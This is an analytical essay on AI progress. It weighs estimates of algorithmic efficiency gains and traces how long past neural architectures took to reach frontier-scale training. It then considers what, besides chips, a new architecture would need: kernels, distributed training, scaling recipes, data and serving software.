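| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Gain over an LSTM, 2012–2023, as compute grew |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
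| Amodei | 4-fold | New ideas and better use of hardware |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | All of training, including better data |

Byrnes thinks scale-dependence explains most of Epoch AI's threefold rate, since Epoch's method would count the transformer's growing lead as a series of new improvements. One of his readers was less sure, because the data include many models of different sizes from each year after 2018, so in principle the statistics could separate better algorithms from more compute. But the reader admitted that the two rose together so closely that the results are very noisy. Ho accepts that scale-dependence matters and that most estimates, including his own, ignored it.

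Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilisation, then buys more chips and finds that the slower connections between them reduce utilisation to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who measures the company's growth in compute by its number of chips has already counted it. Byrnes also calculates that Amodei's remarks imply a total gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he finds implausible. However, Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate and thought progress had been slower in 2020. As Byrnes acknowledges, Amodei has also seen far more unpublished research than he has.

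Epoch AI guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. Ho notes that tenfold a year would make DeepSeek's V3 nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He thinks much of that gain came from better data, because the two models' algorithms are not different enough to explain it. Scale-dependence cannot be the whole explanation either, because models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little.

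In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge also argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. The experiment on Patel's website supports his claim. The researchers took one public model design and one text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain, far less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

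These runs were small, so they could have missed design changes that help mainly at scale and overstated the benefit of filtered text for large models. Still, the experiment is directly relevant to a sudden jump because better text helped old and new designs to a similar degree. A new architecture that learned from text could use today's data immediately, without repeating years of work on data. A paradigm that learned in some other way would not need that work or benefit from it.

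### How soon researchers reach a method's limit

Byrnes cares what past progress consisted of because he thinks researchers soon get close to a method's best efficiency, which would leave little work once a new paradigm starts to do impressive things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he contrasts this with the view that there is a long list of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together make training many times more efficient.

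Byrnes quotes a stronger version of his own view from Christiano. In 2018, Christiano thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in about three years. That is about 60 person-years, twice the upper end of Byrnes's estimate for the next paradigm.

Byrnes's main evidence is his estimate of a less than tenfold gain since 2018, which depends heavily on the gain of up to threefold he attributes to mixture-of-experts models. Replacing that threefold figure with the sevenfold estimate would raise his total to about 20-fold, and using the 20-fold estimate would raise it to about 60-fold. Both totals still imply gains well below threefold a year. But if the first version of a new paradigm were 60 times less efficient than a mature one, Greenblatt's view that large clusters would come first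 would look stronger.

One reader objected that the paper behind Byrnes's figures had tested only six changes, while the field had produced more than 40. The reader also showed that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute to match two public model families from 2023 on a common-sense test, and saw this as a sign of unpublished algorithmic advances. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the difference.

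Byrnes also leaves out changes that he thinks cannot be measured as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. Another reader disagreed, because a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. OpenAI released the first of these models in 2024, seven years after the transformer. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems correctly before it can learn from rewards.

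Reasoning models therefore look like a large gain that researchers found late, on an architecture they already knew well. Byrnes could answer that reasoning models were a new way of using language models, and that his claim concerns only how efficiently people do the same thing. But then we can infer little from his claim about how much a new paradigm might improve after its first impressive results, because some of that improvement could also come from new ways of using it.

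## How long past architectures took to reach the largest training runs

A new architecture cannot cause a sudden jump while it stays in small experiments. Earlier architectures took between about two years and more than twenty to go from first paper to the largest training runs. Existing chips could have saved much of that time in some cases and almost none in others.

### From first paper to frontier

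For this comparison, an architecture reaches the frontier when someone trains a model based on it with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run publicly known at the time. The threshold is a tenth to allow for errors in the compute estimates. The rule is useful only from about 2010, because before then almost any research network could come close to the record. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) puts the largest run before 2010 at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which a desktop computer of the time could finish within a day.

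| Architecture | First paper | First run at the frontier | Compute of that run (FLOP) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 23 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | Google's first LSTM translator, 2014 | about 10^19 | 17 years |
| Diffusion model | 2015 | Meta's Movie Gen, 2024 | just under 10^25 | 9 years |
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | Google's Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 8 × 10^22 | 4 years |
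| Transformer | June 2017 | Google's T5, October 2019 | 4 × 10^22 | 2 years 4 months |
| State-space and linear-attention models | 2021 | None on published figures | 7 × 10^24 (largest so far) | over 5 years |

Some better-known landmarks came later. Google Translate switched to LSTMs in 2016, and GPT-3 set a compute record for transformers in 2020. In 2024 Google confirmed that Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of the leading models, used a mixture of experts.

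Diffusion models became the main method of image generation in 2022, but they used far less compute than the largest language models. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 image generator, below 10^23 FLOP. Diffusion reached the frontier only when companies began to generate video, with Movie Gen, which uses a close variant of diffusion. OpenAI's Sora may have reached it a few months earlier, but any figure for its compute is a guess.

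The last row of the table depends on how much the largest training runs had grown. Nvidia's largest early hybrid, Nemotron-H, used about a third as much compute as GPT-4, enough to have put it at the frontier in 2023. By the time Nvidia published it in April 2025, xAI's Grok 3 had raised the record to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as Nemotron-H.

### What each architecture waited for

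A convolutional network slides the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one with about 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, which took three days on a workstation. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two gaming GPUs. One H100 could now do the arithmetic for AlexNet's training in about 20 minutes.

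AlexNet used about 2,500 times as much compute as the largest run before 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21 months in the decades before 2010. At that pace, a 2,500-fold rise takes 20 years, so slow hardware explains most of the delay. But Nvidia made its GPUs easy to program for general use in 2007, and the labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from were available from 2009. The last few years of the delay probably had more to do with doubts about neural networks, because most vision researchers still preferred hand-designed features.

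An LSTM has gates that control what it keeps in its running summary. The original 1997 version had no gate for discarding old information, and researchers added one around 2000. Translation needed another invention, using one LSTM to read a sentence and a second to write the translation, which researchers introduced in 2014. Google's first version trained for about ten days on eight GPUs and still fell short of the best older translation system. Google spent two more years on engineering and added attention before using LSTMs in its public translation service. Hardware limits and missing inventions both delayed LSTMs, and their effects are hard to separate because nobody could have tested the later ideas at a useful size in 1997.

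A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in many steps. The main obstacles to scaling it up were missing inventions and lack of interest. For five years after the first paper, most image-generation researchers used a rival method in which two networks compete. In 2020 a team at Berkeley simplified the training and got images of similar quality. Others then greatly reduced the computation needed by running diffusion on compressed images. Chips were plentiful throughout, since even the 2022 models needed only a small fraction of the computation used for the largest language models.

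Researchers proposed the basic idea of mixture-of-experts models in 1991, and in 2017 a Google team used it to build a language model with up to 137 billion parameters. After that, engineering problems caused most of the delay in reaching the largest training runs. The experts are small networks, and only a few of them process each token. They sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data. Training can also become unstable or send most of the text to a few experts. The Switch Transformer simplified the routing by using one expert per token, but Meta still trained Llama 3.1 405B without experts in 2024. GPT-4 reportedly used them earlier, though OpenAI has never confirmed it.

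### State-space and linear-attention models

State-space models, like linear attention, keep a running summary of the text. Both can process a whole text in parallel during training, which older recurrent networks could not do. The S4 model made the state-space approach practical in 2021, and its successor Mamba matched transformers of similar size on language in December 2023.

The first obstacle was that linear attention is worse than full attention at retrieving details from a text. Hybrids that keep some layers of full attention solved this. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports scaling laws in which hybrids have a lower loss than pure transformers at every level of compute. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), by October 2026 frontier models used linear attention only in hybrids, with full attention or sliding windows in the other layers.

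The table gives the published sizes of several hybrids. The compute figures assume six operations per active parameter per token. Nvidia describes its models in *Nemotron-H* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | April 2025 | 56 billion | 20 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 |
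| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | October 2025 | 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 |

Nvidia's largest hybrid training run did not grow in 14 months, but Alibaba has since built bigger hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The largest has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

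Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, was the most capable of these models at its release. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that it scored 57.1 on an independent index, while the two leading closed models scored 59.9 and 58.9. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives it 104 billion active parameters. To use a tenth of Grok 4's compute, it would have needed about 80 trillion training tokens, five times the 15.5 trillion that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for the earlier model. Kimi K3 therefore probably used less compute than the largest training runs, even though its ability was close to that of the leading models.

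Engineering problems also slowed the hybrids. Diogenes explains in *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the technical report, that Moonshot's earlier linear attention could not use the fastest circuits on a GPU for part of its work because some of the numbers grew too large. Limiting the range of one quantity solved this. The approach also lost one of its main supporters for a time when MiniMax returned to full attention in 2025.

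But companies had little reason to hurry, because the gain was modest. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and attributes this to several changes besides linear attention. K2 had come out a year earlier, so the improvement is slightly below the usual threefold yearly gain. Nvidia promotes Nemotron 3 Ultra mainly for speed, since it generates text up to six times as fast as comparable open models. An architecture that was 1,000 times as efficient to train would give companies a much stronger reason to move quickly.

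### How the transformer grew 14,000-fold

The transformer beat its rivals in its first paper. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports that on English-to-French translation it outperformed every earlier single model at less than a quarter of the previous best model's training cost. For English to German, the larger version trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. The paper multiplies the training time by the number of GPUs and an estimate of each one's speed:

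3.5 days × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 14,000 times as much as the largest model in "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer less than three years earlier. The real increase may have been closer to 40,000-fold, because the paper's estimate of the Transformer's training compute assumes that the GPUs ran at nearly full speed, and about a third of that is more typical.

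| Model | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (large version) | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 | |
| GPT | June 2018 | 8 × 10^19 | 3.5-fold |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 × 10^21 | 25-fold |
| T5 | October 2019 | 4 × 10^22 | 20-fold |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 8-fold |

Compute grew only a few-fold in the first year, then about 150-fold in the 15 months after GPT-2. A shortage of chips cannot explain the slow start. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that two versions of AlphaGo passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and that no language model reached a similar scale until Google's Meena in January 2020. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, an even smaller gap than OpenAI's figure implies. Google, which owned DeepMind, therefore had nearly enough chips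 for a run of GPT-3's size within months of inventing the transformer.

AlphaGo Zero's computers could not simply have been used to train a model as large as GPT-3. They spent most of their time playing separate games, while a model that large has to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia published its Megatron-LM code for splitting models across chips in September 2019. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a set of case studies of how other developers built models like GPT-3, found that open-source tools of this kind noticeably sped up the work.

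Lack of confidence in large models mattered at least as much. In 2017 the transformer was a translation system, and nobody had shown that a huge one trained on general text would be useful. In 2018 OpenAI used GPT to show that a model could learn from ordinary text first and then adapt to many tasks, and GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had a good reason to spend millions of dollars on a single run only after these results.

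A team that trained a new architecture for 3.5 days on eight H100s would use about 10^21 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 12,500 times as many chips, so it could complete a run 14,000 times as large in about four days. Alexander is right that developers now have the chips for such a rise, but chips account for only part of the three years the transformer took to reach GPT-3's scale. Another two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and developers spent part of that time learning to train models on human feedback.

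### Reasoning models and chips already in place

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the closest recent case of a new method arriving when developers already had far more chips than it needed. The developer gives a trained language model difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes long attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI had reportedly worked on this since 2023. It released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024.

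The first reinforcement learning runs for reasoning models were small. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning for R1, its January 2025 answer to o1. That is a fifth of the compute used to train the underlying language model, and it would have cost about $1 million. For similar models, Nvidia used less than 1% of its base model's compute and Microsoft used less than 0.01%, though both companies also trained their models on reasoning written by other models.

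OpenAI then used ten times as much compute for o3, which it released four months after the full version of o1. OpenAI's chart, which probably shows only reinforcement learning, begins with a version of o1 that used about one ten-thousandth as much compute as o3. In July 2025, xAI's presentation of Grok 4 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. By the one-tenth rule, the method reached the frontier ten months after o1-preview, or about two years after OpenAI reportedly began work on it.

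Even ten months is much longer than the computation needed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, up from 103,000 a year earlier. If o1 needed as much reinforcement learning as R1, and o3 needed ten times that, a tenth of OpenAI's chips could have done the computation for o3's reinforcement learning in four and a half days. This estimate is rough, because o1 was probably a larger model than R1, and chips often run less efficiently when they generate text. Even so, most of the four months probably went to other work, such as finding enough suitable problems and testing training methods. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that larger reinforcement learning runs also created new bottlenecks in computing systems.

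The gains were large on some tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics questions without much more training compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o3 scored 88% on a set of graduate-level science questions where 70% is PhD level. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 also scored 88%, compared with 75% for an average online worker, though running a single puzzle could cost about $3,000.

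Part of this came from letting the models write for longer before they answered. The philosopher Toby Ord compared OpenAI's models and found that the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. GPT-5's results are consistent with another tenfold increase bringing a similar benefit. If the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, as estimated earlier, the jump was worth less than a year of overall AI progress. It was sudden compared with ordinary yearly progress, but small compared with what Byrnes expects.

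People outside the companies had some warning. Researchers had shown in 2022 that language models answer better if they write out their reasoning, and news reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project that could solve school mathematics problems. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed how the model's scores rose with compute. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that the field was at a "crossover point", where a powerful new method was still cheap enough for developers to make big gains quickly. But OpenAI announced o3's results only three months after o1-preview, which gave outsiders little time to study the weaker model.

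This case probably shows how fast a new method can spread under favourable conditions. Developers added reinforcement learning to language models that were already among the world's best, and kept the existing architecture and most of the software. A new architecture that had to be trained from scratch would lose some of these advantages. But if it could be combined with language models, as Greenblatt expects, developers might scale it up almost as quickly.

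### Whether the delays have become shorter

The five completed delays in the first table get shorter with each later invention, from 23 years to a little over two. If their order were random, this would happen only once in 120 times. But an architecture invented in 2017 can be among the completed cases only if it took less than ten years, so any that will take 20 years are not yet included.

The list also leaves out architectures that never came near the frontier, such as capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2017 as an improvement on convolutional networks and which attracted a lot of interest. The starting dates are uncertain too. Mixture of experts has the longest delay of all, 30 years, if it is counted from 1991. The same boom in GPUs and investment helped all five architectures, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

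There is better evidence that developers now scale up a new architecture faster once they decide to try it. Mamba's largest model in December 2023 took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Nvidia's Nemotron-H took 1,300 times as much 16 months later. In the transformer's first 16 months, the largest transformer training run grew by a few dozen times at most. Nvidia could move faster because it already had the chips and years of experience with large language models.

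Companies with enough chips can still hesitate to start a large training run. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers need many experiments to be sure of a method before they pay for a large run. According to the article, Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, even though xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model.

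Possible successors to the transformer remain small. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed the head of Pathway, a company that hopes to replace the transformer with a design that keeps learning from experience. Pathway's model had 150 million parameters in September 2026, about a tenth as many as GPT-2. The history of the six architectures is no guide to whether or when such a model will reach the frontier.

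Byrnes counts from a method's first impressive result, which may be a more relevant starting point for a sudden jump than its first paper. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and reinforcement learning reached the largest training runs ten months after o1-preview. Diffusion took about four years to get from the Berkeley team's images to Movie Gen, though it dominated image generation after two. Two of the three cases fit Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years. But people chose GPT-2 and o1-preview as turning points partly because of what followed, and none of the three methods became superhuman in every field.

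## What a new architecture needs besides chips

The transformer took three years to reach GPT-3's scale even though Google had nearly enough chips from the start. Developers still lacked fast code, ways to train one model on thousands of chips, and reliable rules for choosing its settings. A new architecture would need all of these. The more it could reuse from transformers, the sooner its developers could make good use of existing chips.

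### Code for a single chip

A GPU's main memory is slow compared with its arithmetic, but the GPU also has small memories that are about ten times faster. Programmers write short programs called kernels that control what to load, what to compute and when to save the results. Two kernels for the same calculation can differ several-fold in speed.

The best-known example is FlashAttention. The standard attention kernel wrote the whole table of word-by-word comparisons to main memory and then read it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) divided the table into blocks that fit in the fast memory and saved only running totals, so its kernel had to recalculate parts of the table later.

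On a medium-sized GPT-2 model, the FlashAttention method of computing attention increased the arithmetic from 67 to 75 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40 to 4 gigabytes. The calculation took 7 milliseconds instead of 42. Training GPT-2 became up to three times as fast. The gain was only 15% for BERT-large, an older language model whose training code engineers had already tuned for a speed contest.

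FlashAttention computes the same output as ordinary attention, and its two main techniques were already well established, but it came five years after the transformer.

Kernels also go out of date. On the H100, the third version of FlashAttention ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the second, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Nvidia's next generation of chips then doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but calculated exponentials, which attention also needs, no faster than before. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, found that the exponentials took as long as the matrix multiplications. They calculated some of the exponentials with multiplications and additions instead, and reached 71% of the chip's rated speed. Six months later, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*,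 gained another 7%.

A new architecture could use existing kernels for ordinary matrix multiplications, but its new operations would need their own. Writing kernels has become easier. Zadouri and colleagues used a Python-based tool that compiles code 20 to 30 times as fast as the older method, so programmers can try more variants in a day.

### Whether the chips suit the algorithm

Sometimes an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to running them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two processor cores.

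GPUs are good at dense matrix multiplication, in which nearly every number in one table combines with many numbers in another. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations and involves 3n² numbers, including the result. With two bytes per number, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is:

2n³ operations / (3n² × 2 bytes) = n/3 operations per byte

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second and move about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to or from main memory. To run at full speed, it has to do about 300 operations per byte, which is possible when multiplying matrices with about 900 rows and columns. Adding two long lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes, so the chip does about 6 × 10^11 operations per second, roughly 1/1,800 of its rated speed.

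Memory traffic could cancel out most of a large algorithmic gain. Suppose a new method needs 1,000 times less arithmetic than a transformer but is as limited by memory as adding two lists of numbers. A transformer at 40% utilisation does about 700 times as many operations per second on the same chip, so the new method would be only 1.4 times as fast overall.

This example is close to the worst case, but milder versions are common. Before FlashAttention, researchers had proposed many approximate attention methods that needed much less arithmetic, but Dao and colleagues point out that many were no faster in practice.

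Programmers can often reduce memory traffic by keeping data in the fast memory. They can also process many examples at once, so that the chip loads each parameter only once for all of them. This works less well for an AI whose copies keep learning separately, because each copy soon has its own parameters.

Adding chips does not speed up steps that must happen in order. Suppose a brain-like AI needs 10^9 seconds of experience, about 32 years, and updates itself 100 times per second of experience. If each of the 10^11 updates takes 10 microseconds, training takes 12 days on any number of chips. With 1,000 updates per second of experience, it takes nearly four months. Messages between distant chips would lengthen training further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its largest Llama 3 model, puts their delay at up to tens of microseconds. The developer could still use spare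 chips to train several versions at once.

Capsule networks, proposed as a successor to convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, explain that programmers had tuned only a small set of standard operations for these chips. In the popular software, the fastest way to run capsule networks' unusual operations was to build them from standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary.

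Hooker worries that more specialised chips will make unusual ideas even more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips designed for transformers may already be holding back text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it at once.

Byrnes does not expect GPUs to be the best possible chips for the next paradigm, but he thinks they will work well enough once researchers write suitable software. In reply to a reader, he noted that engineers designed GPUs for graphics, and that people already use them for many algorithms other than deep neural networks. Another reader agreed that a new design could probably run on GPUs, but warned that adapting it might take years if the original version was very inefficient.

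Recent experience partly supports Byrnes. Linear attention and state-space models were awkward to run on GPUs until programmers turned most of the computation into matrix multiplications. But these designs are closely related to the transformer. A more brain-like algorithm, with irregular connections and constant small updates, might be harder to adapt.

If a method could not run well on GPUs, there would be no overhang. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, after which factories still have to produce it in bulk. The startup Extropic is trying this with Z1, a chip that links each of its basic units to only 16 others. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a transformer-like model designed for the chip and estimates that running it on Z1 uses over 100 times less energy than on a GPU. That is the company's own figure, and other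 chips still have to do part of the work. Even if the estimate is right, existing GPUs would not benefit.

### Training across thousands of chips

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to divide it. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s and combined four methods:

- Several chips in one server share each large matrix.
- Different groups of chips hold different layers.
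- Chips divide a long text into segments.
- Separate groups process different texts, then combine what they have learned.

With these methods, Meta got between 38% and 43% of the chips' rated speed. The chips still had to work in step, and one failure could stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 2.8 hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual work.

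In a few years, developers became much better at keeping training runs going despite failures. Meta's training run for OPT-175B had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) calculates that dealing with failures took 56% of the total time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance later kept a three-month job productive for up to 97% of the time.

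| Training run | GPUs | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT-175B | 992 | 44% |
| Meta's Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | over 90% |
| ByteDance's three-month job | 9,600 | up to 97% |

Most of these failure-handling tools would also work for a new architecture, since a faulty chip or cable interrupts any kind of training. They would be essential on a very large cluster. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 2.7 hours between failures for Llama 3's 16,000 GPUs. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes. Ten H100s would probably run for weeks without one.

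The software that divides up the model is harder to reuse. The research institute Ai2 built its training software for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. When its engineers tried mixture-of-experts models, training slowed as they added experts, even though the arithmetic per token barely changed. The software was still moving and updating every expert, including those a token did not use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineers replaced the main method of dividing the model and wrote new kernels, nine years after Google built its large mixture-of-experts language model.

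Some tuning has to wait until the large run. Wan and colleagues found that choices based on small tests often worked poorly at large scale, so ByteDance began with a simple version of its code and kept improving it during training. Utilisation rose 1.25-fold for a dense model and 1.58-fold for a mixture-of-experts model. The lower utilisation at the start was a small loss compared with a 1,000-fold gain, but ByteDance's engineers already had experience with large models when they wrote the simple version.

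### A recipe for scaling up

A scaling recipe can contain mistakes that waste compute, as OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text did. The rule, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, was that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

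In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the earlier scaling exponents after training over 400 models. They found that the exponents for model size and amount of training text should both be about 0.5, so ten times the compute should go into a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on almost five times as much text. It scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

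| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which engineers normally lower during a run so that the parameters settle. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the team's estimate of the relationship between text and model size. Later researchers found other causes, including how Kaplan's team had counted the computation in small models.

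Leading researchers made this mistake, which wasted about six-sevenths of the compute in a run of 10^23 FLOP. Developers of a new architecture could make a similar one, because they would have to fit their own curves from scratch.

Fitting the curves would not take much compute by current standards. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP for each run. It then extrapolated to a run with 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these, which gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and chose 405 billion. Meta also used these runs to predict the final model's score on a science test quite accurately. Each run would take at most a few minutes on the cluster of 100,000 H100s, but understanding why a curve bends the wrong way could take much longer.

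A recipe also has to include settings such as the learning rate, which would be too expensive to tune on the largest model. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues published μP (maximal update parametrization), a method for carrying settings over from a small model to a large one.

The method follows from how a neuron adds up its inputs. In a network of width n, each neuron in the inner layers adds up about n terms. The weights start out random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in directions that line up with the inputs, so the effects of those changes add together and grow as n. To keep both effects the same size in every model, engineers set:

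initial weights ∝ 1/√n

learning rate ∝ 1/n

These rules apply to the inner layers when training with AdamW and similar optimizers. With them, a learning rate that works well in a narrow model should also work well in a wider one, after dividing it by how many times wider the second model is. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model once, and the larger model outperformed OpenAI's published version.

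Meta's settings for Llama 3 follow nearly the same pattern. The 405-billion-parameter model is four times as wide as the 8-billion one, and its learning rate was 3.75 times lower.

Another network built from matrix multiplications could probably use similar rules. A brain-like algorithm that changed its connections in some other way would need new rules, which its developers might have to find by trial and error.

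### Data and practice tasks

Language models need large amounts of prepared text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the startup Reflection trained its first open-weight model on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection built separate processes for selecting web pages, computer code and scientific documents, and for removing duplicates.

Reinforcement learning also requires practice tasks and a way to mark the answers. Beam's tasks included programming, mathematics, web search and office work. The model made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, about 40 per second. For programming tasks, engineers have to provide isolated computers called sandboxes, where the model can run its code safely.

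A new architecture that learned from text could use the same text, practice tasks and sandboxes as existing models. A program that tests code works equally well whatever kind of AI wrote the code. Developers would only have to match the tasks' difficulty to the new model's ability.

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need no such collection of data, but even an AI that learns as efficiently as a person needs experience to learn from. If it reaches adult level in two weeks, as he suggests, it gets through 20 years of experience more than 500 times as fast as a person does. Nobody could talk to it at that speed, so it would have to learn mainly from text, recordings and simulations.

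Finding enough text would be easy, since developers already have far more than a person encounters while growing up. Realistic practice at running a company or doing laboratory research would be harder to find. If the AI needed real-world feedback to learn those skills, more chips would not make that feedback arrive faster.

### Serving software and skilled people

Running a trained model also requires specialised software. As a transformer generates text, it stores a record of every token so far. Early serving programs reserved enough memory for the longest possible answer and wasted most of it on short ones. A method called PagedAttention assigns memory in small pieces as the answer grows, and lets several answers to one question share the record of that question. Meta used it to generate training examples for Llama 3, which more than doubled the output per chip.

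Serving software matters even before a company has customers, because reinforcement learning also involves generating huge numbers of answers. A new architecture could reuse the parts of this software that distribute requests between machines, but might need a different way of managing memory. A team that wanted only to train the AI and use it internally could put off much of the remaining work.

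Experienced engineers would probably be the easiest input to transfer to a new architecture. The leading companies already employ people who know how to track down a training failure or judge whether a result will hold at scale. Their work involves constant adjustment. Over three months on ByteDance's computers, Wan and colleagues recorded 9,582 restarts to change the code or the data.

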